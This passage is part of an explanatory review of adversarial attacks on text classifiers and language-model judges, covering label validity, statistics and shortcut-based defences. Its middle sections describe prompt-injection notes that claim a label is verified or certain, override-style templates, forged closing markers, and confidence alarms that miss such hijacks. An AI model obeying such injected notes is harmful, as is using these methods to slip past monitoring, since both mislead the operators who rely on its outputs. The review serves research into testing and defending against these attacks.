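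$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{TN}} .$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 between phrases and 0.10 for each of the other two parts. The standard error is then 0.023, about seven times the 0.0034 we would get by wrongly treating all 2,000 shifts as independent. Adding more texts would barely reduce it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only five phrases. Using 20 phrases and 100 texts would take the same number of queries and reduce the standard error to 0.015.

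These figures apply to the claim that new phrases from the same explanation will work. If the claim concerns only the five phrases already tested, the standard error falls to 0.0055 because it no longer includes differences between phrases. An experiment can therefore estimate the effect of its own phrases precisely even when its estimate for new phrases from the same explanation is imprecise.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in a flip rate with a bootstrap. They draw phrases and texts at random, with replacement, from those tested, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form a 95 percent confidence interval. With only five phrases, this interval will tend to be too narrow, because five phrases are a poor guide to how much phrases vary. Similarly, one extra dataset or model is a poor guide to how much results vary across datasets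 or models, however many texts are tested.

### Does the text still deserve its label?

None of these statistics help if the phrase changes the text's true label. Suppose readers find that 80 percent of the texts flipped by the explanation-derived phrase kept their true label, compared with 95 percent of those flipped by the control. If we count only those texts as successes, the success rate falls from 30 percent to 24 percent for the explanation-derived phrase and from 12 percent to about 11 percent for the control. The advantage of using the explanation shrinks from 18 points to about 13.

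A label check needs to include unaltered texts, because readers mislabel some of those too. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label a mixture of original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. No participant saw two versions of the same review in this part of the survey. Participants gave the original label to 88.8 percent of the unaltered reviews and 71.9 percent of the altered ones. The paper concludes that people would put 28 percent of the altered reviews in a different class, but that figure includes ordinary mistakes. If readers err equally often on altered reviews, the attacks changed the correct label of about 22 percent of them.

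Readers gave the original label to 85.9 percent of the reviews altered by TextFooler, but to only 55.4 percent of those altered by BAE or CLARE, which is little better than guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference between TextFooler's reviews and the originals. But participants judged only about 210 reviews per attack, so the true gap could be anything from zero to about eight percentage points. Most of the edits replaced words, so the results might be different for inserted phrases.

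The result for TextFooler is close to that of its developers, who reported in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) that 92 percent of altered film reviews kept their label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues applied a stricter test in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), asking readers to rate from 1 to 5 whether an edit had preserved a text's meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged only 3.28, and those of an attack using a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

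Morris and colleagues then added a grammar checker to TextFooler and raised its similarity requirements until readers agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent, depending on the dataset. Removing only the requirement for similar words raised it to 53–87 percent. A high success rate may therefore be due more to lenient rules than to an effective search method. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, but when both searches followed TextFooler's original rules on film reviews, the genetic search succeeded more often (95.0 versus 91.1 percent), though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

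Requiring an insertion attack to preserve the exact meaning is too strict, since added words nearly always add some meaning. Readers should instead judge which label the whole text deserves. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, had five people rate each sampled text on a five-point scale and used the median. A review counted as still positive only if the median was above the midpoint, so one that had become neutral failed. That rule would catch an insertion that turns a clear complaint into a mixed opinion.

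### A misleading figure of 90 percent

No human read most of the attacked texts considered for the Adversarial GLUE test set. For word-level attacks on SST-2, the film-review task, Wang and colleagues discarded 61.5 percent of the texts for failing to fool other models and 16.0 percent for having too many changed words. Readers removed another 8.1 percent because they disagreed about the label, and 3.9 percent because they agreed on a different one. The test set therefore doesn't show that about 90 percent of attacked texts are invalid or ambiguous, although Wang and colleagues present the figure that way and *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats it.

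Readers thus rejected just over half of the texts they saw. Some unaltered texts would have failed too. The readers averaged 89 percent accuracy on ordinary SST-2 texts, so if their errors were independent, about 9 percent of such texts would not get the required four correct votes out of five.

Choosing texts that fool several models may also have raised the rejection rate. If an edit turns praise into criticism, every good classifier will change its label, and the text will look like an attack that transfers well. Transfer is therefore poor evidence of a real weakness unless people have checked the labels.

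Adversarial GLUE also includes texts with inserted distractions, such as "and true is true" or a random web address. Wang and colleagues exempted these texts from the check because they considered them valid by definition. That is reasonable for a statement that is always true, but it would not be for phrases from an explanation, which often express an opinion.

### Later evidence, and models as readers

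Low label validity also affects human-written attacks and later automatic ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people chose the word replacements, and only 58 percent of the texts that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that 59 percent of its altered financial news texts kept their label, compared with 50 percent for the most successful rival attack. A plain paraphrasing model preserved every label in the same small check but fooled the classifier far less often. According to the paper, such rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the instructions and on how strict the readers are.

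Language models seem to preserve meaning better than older attacks. In the 2024 misinformation study, two linguists compared how well meaning was preserved in texts rewritten by a language model and by the best older attack. When they had a clear preference, they chose the language model's version in 64 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the task. These comparisons don't establish whether either version still deserved its label, and the linguists agreed only 75 percent of the time.

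Researchers increasingly use language models as the readers, too. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.5 percent of unaltered film reviews but to only 61 to 66 percent of those altered by five attacks. For news stories, the share fell from 89.4 percent to between 73 and 87 percent. Some of these drops may reflect real changes of label, but the edits may also have fooled GPT-4o, which is itself a classifier. People would have to label a sample of the altered texts to tell the two apart.

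In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model disagreed with human labels for hate speech on 12 to 14 percent of texts. If such a model labels 14 percent of altered texts differently from their original labels, that may be no more than its usual error rate on ordinary texts.

High agreement can also be misleading. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that people and a language model judge agreed 94 percent of the time on whether an edit to a test question left the correct answer unchanged. But nearly all of those edits were valid. If 95 percent of edits are valid, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 95 percent of the time. A more useful measure is the share of invalid edits that the judge catches.

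Some kinds of edit need more human checking than others. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), GPT-5 rated how well different edits preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Reformatting the text as a bulleted list scored 1.000, adding sentiment scored 0.887, and adding appeals to authority scored 0.717. Inserting cue words is more like adding sentiment or appeals to authority than like reformatting.

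*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a formal test of whether a model can replace human readers. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person did, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the people. For an insertion attack, the test should use altered texts, since a model that passes on ordinary reviews might still misjudge texts that contain the inserted phrase.

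## Do inserted phrases work on language models used as classifiers and judges?

A language model that labels or grades texts is a classifier, and inserted text can change its answers. The insertions that work best on recent models are short notes that tell the model which label to give. An attacker can write such a note without an explanation of the model.

### Evidence, instructions and claims

The inserted words described so far, such as "captivating", mostly act as evidence for a label. To use them, an attacker has to find out which words the classifier associates with that label.

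A language model receives its task in words, so an attacker can also influence it with instructions. The operator's prompt contains a question, the permitted labels and the text to classify, and the model reads these as one sequence. The model is trained to follow instructions and use stated facts, but it doesn't reliably distinguish the operator's sentences from those in the text. An attacker can therefore insert an instruction to choose a label, or a claim that someone has already verified the label. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

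Neither version needs an attribution. The attacker has to know the name of the target label, which is often public or easy to guess, but not which words the model associates with it. If the attacker changes the label named in the note from "business" to "sports", the model's answer should change too. This is a simple way to tell the two kinds of insertion apart, since "captivating" pushes a review towards only one label. Label validity is also less of a problem, because a football report is still about football when a note in it says it is world news.

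### Query words and claims of relevance

Some researchers who build search engines now use language models to judge which passages answer a query. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, asked nine models to score passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The passages the models overrated often contained the query's words. Those GPT-4 overrated contained 80 percent of the query's words on average, compared with 69 percent for the passages it correctly rejected.

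They then inserted queries into 100-word strings of random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26 percent of these strings perfectly relevant. In a separate test, they began each string with a sentence claiming that the passage answered the query. All but one of the larger models still gave every string a 0. Inserting the query worked better than claiming to answer it in these tests, but they tried only one claim.

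In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) used the same scoring scale with GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When they put the query at the start of an unrelated passage, GPT-4o never scored the passage 2 or 3, and Llama scored it 3 less than 1 percent of the time. The same insertion worked much better on rerankers, smaller models trained to score relevance. MonoT5-large ranked 26 percent of the altered passages in the top five of a hundred, and 57 percent when the query appeared three times.

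These results suggest that newer general-purpose models are harder to fool with words that match the query. But Tamber and Lin used passages unrelated to the query. They did not repeat the harder test by Alaofi and colleagues, who found that models made larger errors on real search results that failed to answer the query.

### A short phrase that inflates grades

Language models also grade the quality of texts. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a universal phrase that would raise the grade of any text. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, and built the phrase one word at a time. At each step they tried every word in an English vocabulary and kept the one that gave the highest average score:

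$$w_{l+1}=\arg\max_{w\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E_x\big[\hat s(x;w_1,\dots,w_l,w)\big],\qquad \hat s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\,P(k\mid x).$$

Here $P(k\mid x)$ is the probability that the judge gives text $x$ a grade of $k$, so $\hat s$ is the expected grade. Raina and colleagues searched for phrases using 40 summaries or 24 dialogue responses, then tested the phrases on texts about other passages and conversations. The method is simple, but with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, finding a four-word phrase on 40 summaries takes about 3.2 million grades.

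They attacked two ways of grading. In absolute scoring, the judge grades one text at a time, here from 1 to 5. In comparative scoring, it chooses the better of two texts. The table shows the effect of four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl, with a separate phrase for each row and method.

| Texts and quality graded | Grade before | Grade after | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
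| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50.0% | 53.9% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50.0% | 54.1% |

Comparative scoring was much harder to attack. Raina and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of texts in both orders and averaged the results, so a phrase that only made the judge favour the first text would give no advantage. The phrase had to help its text in either position and against any other text.

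The results are more mixed than the abstract, which describes the phrases as making larger judges give top marks regardless of the text. Phrases for dialogue continuity transferred well to Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, but those for overall quality were less effective on the stronger models, and those for summaries had mixed success. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, perhaps because the longer ones fitted FlanT5-xl too closely. Raina and colleagues did not test whether the comparative attacks transferred.

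A later test found almost no transfer. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, added one of the dialogue phrases to answers graded by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. The average grades of the three models that wrote the answers rose from 7.29 to 7.41, from 7.83 to 7.92 and from 8.06 to 8.17 out of 10. Both the judge and the questions were new, so either change could explain the failure. Adding claims that most people would give the answer top marks did no better, changing the averages by −0.04 to +0.03.

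Raina and colleagues also tried to detect attacked texts by measuring how improbable they were under a language model. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. But half of the test texts contained an attack, so flagging every text would score 0.67.

### Larger comparisons of attacks on judges

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* and found that fixed templates were more reliable than searched phrases. The attacks added text to deliberately poor answers, or replaced or rewrote the answers. The most effective attack was a template that combined several tricks, such as telling the judge to disregard its instructions and pretending that the grading was already finished. On machine translation, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time when the judge graded one answer and 51.1 percent of the time when the judge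 compared the answer with a better one.

Both rates are hard to interpret. For single answers, Li and colleagues counted a success whenever

$$0.1\,(s'-s)-(q'-q)>0,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the judge's grades out of 10 before and after the attack, and $q$ and $q'$ are automatic estimates of the answer's quality between 0 and 1. They subtracted the change in quality so that an attack would get no credit for improving the answer. But inserted text can also make the answer worse. If the estimated quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the judge's grade doesn't change, the result is +0.05. A judge that completely ignored the insertion would then count as fooled.

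This may partly explain why the average success rate against GPT-5 was 83 percent even though the formula's average value was only 0.12, or about one point out of ten. For comparisons, Li and colleagues counted every failure to choose the better answer, including those that would have occurred without an attack. A judge that chose at random would therefore produce a success rate of 50 percent.

The evidence against phrases found by search is clearer. Attacks that used gradients or searched a vocabulary, including the greedy search of Raina and colleagues, had negative average values on all four judges in this experiment. The searches were limited, so longer ones might have done better.

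The operator's prompt mattered as much as the choice of judge. A template that faked a finished evaluation succeeded against the small model Mistral-7B 37.5 percent of the time with one grading prompt and 96.3 percent with another. A phrase that works on a model may therefore fail on the same model if the operator rewrites the prompt.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that search could still make attacks more successful. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the grade by at least two points or changed the verdict. When the attacker could alter only the submitted text, a plain instruction to give a high grade succeeded in 42 percent of attempts, and text improved by a genetic search succeeded in 53 percent. Putting a string of rare words before the plain instruction, a trick from the winning entry in a public competition, lowered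 its success rate to 36 percent.

They also had several models vote. Committees of seven varied models reduced the success rate to 10 to 19 percent, depending on the attack. They name only five judges, so it is unclear which models made up these committees.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies and lists nine attacks, eight of them on judges. In one, emoji split harmful words into fragments, which lowered the share of harmful text that judges detected by 12 percent on average. In another, some judges accepted answers as correct up to 80 or 90 percent of the time when the answers contained only a punctuation mark or the standard opening of a worked solution. Neither attack uses an instruction or ordinary evidence for a label.

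The survey also describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses gradients to find text that makes a judge choose one answer over the others. It succeeded 89 to 99 percent of the time on the models used in the search. Text found on Llama 3 succeeded 88 percent of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 percent against GPT-4. Text found by search can therefore transfer well to other models, even though it did poorly in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

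### A note that names the label

Most of these judges are now old. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (November 2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues tested five current systems that sort texts into fixed categories. Three were language models: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The other two, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, were dedicated decision models, which choose among given options instead of writing free text.

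The main task was to sort news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each article, Yao and colleagues drew a target at random from the three wrong topics. Articles were eligible if the model didn't already assign them to the target topic, including a few it had misclassified in some other way. The researchers called an attack a hijack if it produced the target label.

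They used two notes. The plain note contained a claim that editors had verified the target label. The certain note added a sentence with a claim that the label was certain and an instruction to give it all the probability. Writing either note requires no queries to the model.

Yao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, an alarm that sends an answer to a person when the model's confidence is low. They set the alarm using separate, unaltered articles so that it flagged about 5 percent of them. The table shows what percentage of eligible articles each note hijacked and what percentage of those hijacks the alarm missed. The first number in each cell comes from the main run of 200 articles and the second from a larger run of 400.

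| System | Plain note, hijacked | Plain note, missed | Certain note, hijacked | Certain note, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60 / 65 | 67 / 36 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 95 |
| Kimi-K3 | 26 / 31 | 54 / 54 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 / 30 | 73 / 53 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1 / 1 | all 3 hijacks | 74 / 75 | 94 / 77 |
| Jev 1.14 | 7 / 10 | 92 / 68 | 11 / 16 | 90 / 59 |

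The random targets help to show that the notes did more than confuse the models. If a note only caused random errors, about a third of the wrong answers would match the target, so the hijack rate could not reach 99 percent. Even the plain note's 23 percent on Qwen3.8-Flash would require the model to be wrong on about 70 percent of articles, which seems unlikely from confusion alone.

The certain note also worked without its request for probability. A version that called the label certain and ruled out the other topics hijacked every eligible article on the three language models. A firm enough claim can therefore work as well as an instruction about the output.

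Yao and colleagues also let an attacker query each model and search 840 combinations of handwritten parts, using 20 articles for the search and 110 others to test the result. On Qwen3.8-Flash, the search returned the certain note. It helped more against the decision models, where the combinations it found hijacked 95 percent of eligible articles on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78 percent on Jev 1.14. A model that resists a plain claim may therefore still be vulnerable to one chosen by search.

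### Why the confidence alarm misses so many

Yao and colleagues first measured how well low confidence separates hijacks from ordinary answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijack has lower confidence than a randomly chosen ordinary answer. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. With 15 different injected texts combined, AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 on every system. With the plain note alone, it was 0.90 to 0.93 on the three language models.

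An alarm with an AUROC that high can still fail badly. Suppose a model gives 90 of 100 ordinary answers with a confidence of 0.99, the other ten with less than 0.70, and all hijacks with 0.80. Each hijack is less confident than 90 of the ordinary answers, so AUROC is 0.90. But if the alarm can go off for only five ordinary answers, its cutoff must be below 0.70, and it misses every hijack.

The real results were less extreme but had the same cause. In the main run, the cutoffs on the three language models were between 0.62 and 0.72. One hijacked answer from gpt-6-luna had a confidence of 0.73 and did not set off the alarm. Across both runs, the alarm missed 36 to 73 percent of the plain note's hijacks on the language models. When the alarm was allowed to go off for 10 percent of ordinary articles, it still missed 22 to 45 percent.

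The cutoff is also imprecise because it depends on a few unusual answers. When 100 articles are used to set the alarm, the cutoff is the confidence of the fifth least confident answer. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 articles from a set of 500, the alarm usually missed between 24 and 64 percent of plain-note hijacks on gpt-6-luna.

The certain note made the problem worse by raising the model's confidence in the wrong label. In the main run, the hijacks it caused had a median confidence of 0.96 to 0.99 on the language models. The same happened on film reviews, where the alarm missed 98 to 100 percent of these hijacks.

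Asking a second language model did not help. When the certain note hijacked one of the three, each of the others chose the same wrong topic at least 99 percent of the time. Voting can therefore fail when the same note works on every model. Jev 1.14 worked better as a second check because it gave the same wrong answer only 10 to 12 percent of the time. Combining it with the confidence alarm stopped most hijacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. However, Jev 1.14 and gpt-6-luna disagreed on 6 percent of ordinary articles, so this check alone exceeded the 5 percent alarm limit.

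### Rules for handling the text

Yao and colleagues next tried to stop the model from following the notes. One prompt briefly warned the model that the article was untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. Another put markers around the article and gave explicit rules to treat everything between them as data. The table shows the percentage of eligible articles hijacked by the certain note.

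| System | No defence | Brief warning | Markers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 100 | 99 | 33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

The brief warning reduced the plain note's hijack rate on the language models by 13 to 22 percentage points but barely affected the certain note. Markers and rules worked much better, and accuracy on ordinary articles changed by at most one point.

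The weaker result on gpt-6-luna was largely due to where the rules were. They came after the question, whereas on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash they were in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions. When Yao and colleagues moved the same rules into the system message on gpt-6-luna, the hijack rate fell from 33 to 3 percent. A system message that also described the model's role and task lowered it to 1 percent.

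The placement of the rules mattered even more when the attacker knew the markers. A forged closing marker can make an inserted note appear to be outside the article. On gpt-6-luna, this hijacked 89 percent of eligible articles when the rules came after the question, and 3 or 4 percent when they were in the system message. This is good evidence for using the system message on gpt-6-luna, but Yao and colleagues compared placements only on that model. They also did not test the markers and rules separately, or test either defence on film reviews.

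Li and colleagues had found no benefit from similar defences. Attack success was one or two points higher with delimiters and added instructions than with no defence. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and even the poorly placed rules on gpt-6-luna prevented two thirds of hijacks, so placement alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues' measure of success may contribute. If an unchanged grade counts as a successful attack whenever the insertion lowers the answer's estimated quality, a defence that makes the judge ignore the insertion will appear to fail.

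### Phrases taken from a judge's explanations

Very little published work builds insertions from a language model judge's attributions, stated reasons or internal features. Al Masoud and colleagues list nine attacks, none of which does so, though their survey of 45 studies could easily have missed some. Three other lines of work come close to doing this.

The most direct evidence comes from Sultana and colleagues' Dynamic Deceptor, where using the model's stated reasons to guide the attack gave mixed results. But the attack rewrites whole messages, so these results don't show whether a phrase taken from the reasons would work when inserted into other texts.

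Some researchers look for patterns in a judge's errors. Alaofi and colleagues did this by hand, noticing that query words affected the judge and then testing the effect by inserting them. BiasScope, a 2026 system described by Al Masoud and colleagues, automates a similar process. One language model proposes biases in a judge and tests whether they cause mistakes. On a benchmark built to provoke such mistakes, even strong judges were wrong more than half the time. The proposed biases work like a global explanation, but BiasScope is meant to evaluate judges, not to find phrases for an attack.

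Work on internal features is at an earlier stage. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. But much of the research the paper draws on concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content rather than assign a wrong label.

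The material for a direct test already exists. In experiments by Alazraki and colleagues, the judge wrote a critique before each grade, but the researchers used only the grades to train their attack. A researcher could collect the qualities that such critiques praise, turn them into phrases, and insert the phrases into new answers. For comparison, the test would also need to insert random phrases and a plain claim about the grade.

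Such phrases could become more useful to attackers as defences against injected instructions improve. A model can follow a rule to ignore instructions in an article, but it still has to use the article's words to decide what the article is about. Markers and rules may therefore do little against a phrase that works as evidence of the topic. Yao and colleagues did not test such phrases.

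## How can a classifier be made less dependent on such phrases?

Where rules for handling untrusted text don't help, a developer can retrain a classifier to rely less on particular words, as Bayer and colleagues did with their altered texts. The developer can also change how the classifier combines the parts of a text, or add a detector for altered texts. Recent studies rarely test these defences against inserted phrases, so the most direct evidence still comes from spam filters from 2008.

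### Finding shortcuts with executable tests

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. The main test used MNLI's pairs of premises and hypotheses. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One line, for instance, tests whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or another negation from a fixed list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description.

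The researchers could then run each pattern on every example and count how often it occurred with each label. They measured the association by the odds ratio,

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(y\mid b)\,/\,\big(1-P(y\mid b)\big)}{P(y\mid \text{not }b)\,/\,\big(1-P(y\mid \text{not }b)\big)},$$

where $b$ means that the pattern is present and $y$ is the label. The ratio is 1 if the pattern reveals nothing about the label. A pattern had to reach at least 1.5 and be statistically significant on 70 percent of the examples, after a correction for the number of patterns tried, and then pass again on the other 30 percent. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate ones. From those that replicated, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

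A pattern can predict the label in the data without influencing the classifier. To test for influence, GPT-4o rewrote texts so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new text without seeing the intended label. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that a classifier used a pattern if its removal lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 0.01 level.

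### What the classifiers relied on

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same verdicts in three training runs. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change on BERT (points) | Pairs of texts | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
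| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
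| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as evidence that a classifier may not use a pattern even when its odds ratio is very high. But removing this pattern lowered BERT's probability more than removing either of the two patterns above it, which they counted as confirmed. The pattern failed the test because only 27 pairs of texts were available. By their own estimate, a test with that many pairs had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the chance is even lower at the 0.01 level. A four-in-five chance would require about 120 pairs. It is therefore unclear whether the two classifiers use the pattern. The fourth row is better evidence for the general point, because its pattern has an odds ratio of 5.39, yet removing it from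 78 texts had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

The nine confirmed patterns also overlap. Three measure shared words, five involve negations or absolute words such as "always", and one measures length. A single edit often removed several of them. In one published example, an edit removed four, so the change in probability can't be credited to any one pattern.

The edits could have lowered the probabilities for other reasons. The texts came from the training data, and a classifier may be less confident about any rewording of a text it has already seen. A reviewer who checked 50 of the MNLI edits also found that five had weakened the original relationship between the sentences. If such changes lowered BERT's probability by 60 points on a tenth of the texts, the average would fall by 6 points. These reasons can't explain the whole drop, because the same edits barely affected RoBERTa for some patterns.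 Rewording the same texts while keeping the pattern in place would show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone.

### What retraining achieved

The patterns can also guide retraining. The developer uses them to sort training texts into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation, and balances the groups so that the pattern no longer predicts the label. One method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the classifier's last layer on these groups. Another, called product of experts, trains the main model together with a small model that sees only the patterns:

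$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{patterns}}(y\mid b(x)).$$

The small model already accounts for whatever the patterns predict, so the main model gains little by learning them again. The developer then discards the small model.

A weighted version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent. HANS is a test set in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, so a classifier that treats shared words as proof of entailment is wrong half the time. RoBERTa's accuracy rose only 4.1 points, from 74.5 percent. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by at most 1.2 points. Results varied considerably between training runs. With the unweighted version, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs with the simplest kind of word overlap was 37 percent in one run and 75 percent in another.

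Ravuru and Srivastava also tested toxicity classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by which of eight identities each comment mentioned, such as Christian or Black, and reported accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer raised that accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 percent for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1 percent. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 percent.

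Neither method was best on both tasks. On CivilComments, the weighted product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy only to 64.7 percent. On MNLI, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. The researchers suggest that retraining the last layer is enough for CivilComments because its shortcuts mostly point to one label, while MNLI's are spread over three.

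The benefit of finding patterns with a language model also depended on the training method. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 71.8 percent with their patterns and 68.2 percent with a list of high-PMI words filtered by the same statistical tests. With product of experts, an unfiltered PMI list did better than their patterns, at 69.3 percent against 66.0.

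### Removing a pattern is not the reverse of inserting it

None of these tests inserted a pattern into a text that lacked it, which is what an attacker would do. Inserting a pattern can have a very different effect from removing it, even in a linear classifier. Suppose "terrific" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the positive label. Removing it from a glowing review with log-odds of 6 only lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.989. Adding it to a mildly negative review with log-odds of −1 raises the score from 0.27 to 0.62 and flips the label. Adding it to a scathing review with log-odds of −8 barely changes the score.

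In a transformer, the pattern's effect also depends on the words around it. A removal test uses texts in which the pattern already fits its surroundings and usually agrees with the label. An attacker inserts it into texts with a different label, where its effect may be stronger or weaker.

This difference affects how to read *UNMASK*'s results on sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Most were lists of openly evaluative words such as "best", "terrific" and "perfect". They had enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and their test found that BERT relied on none of them. Removing the patterns changed the probability of the associated label by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

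The researchers say they expected this, because sentiment words are real evidence for the label, and they conclude that BERT had learned to ignore the correlations. Neither statement fits their other results. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are real evidence of toxicity, but removing them lowered BERT's probability of the toxic label by 67 points, more than removing any other pattern did. And when Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the sentiment patterns from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1 to 72.2 percent. Erasing a direction is much cruder than removing a word, but such a large drop is hard to explain if BERT ignores these words.

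A likelier explanation is that the edits had to keep each review's sentiment. If GPT-4o removes "terrific" from a positive review, it has to leave or add enough other praise to keep the review positive. The null result then shows that BERT can recognise praise without particular words, but "terrific" could still affect how it classifies a hostile review.

It also doesn't contradict XAI-Attack, in which inserting words such as "strain" flipped many snippets. Bayer and colleagues inserted words instead of removing them, used a different model, kept only the attempts that succeeded, and found different words. "Strain" is so rare in SST-2 that a sample of 5,000 training texts would contain only about eight examples, roughly two thirds of them negative. Even if GPT-4o had proposed the word, it would almost certainly have failed the statistical tests. A classifier can therefore pass this kind of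 audit and still be vulnerable to a rare word.

### Splitting a message into parts

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, stopped good words from cancelling out spammy ones by splitting each message into parts and treating it as spam if any part was spam. If part $j$ has a probability $p_j$ of being spam, the message's probability is

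$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_j (1-p_j).$$

Suppose one part of a message has a spam probability of 0.9 and another has 0.2, so the total is 0.92. If a spammer adds enough good words to the second part to reduce its probability to 0.01, the total falls only to 0.90.

The defence works only if the good words end up in a different part from the spammy ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half. Another sorts its words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups by how often they occur in spam and in legitimate mail. The other two, projection and subtraction, compare the whole message with average spam and average legitimate mail.

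They sorted 36,674 emails by date into 11 sets, trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 words to half of the spam in the test set, choosing from a list of 1,000 that were much more common in legitimate mail. The table shows recall, the share of all spam caught, with each filter adjusted so that 90 percent of the messages it blocked were spam. The last column gives estimated recall on the attacked half alone, assuming recall on the other half didn't change.

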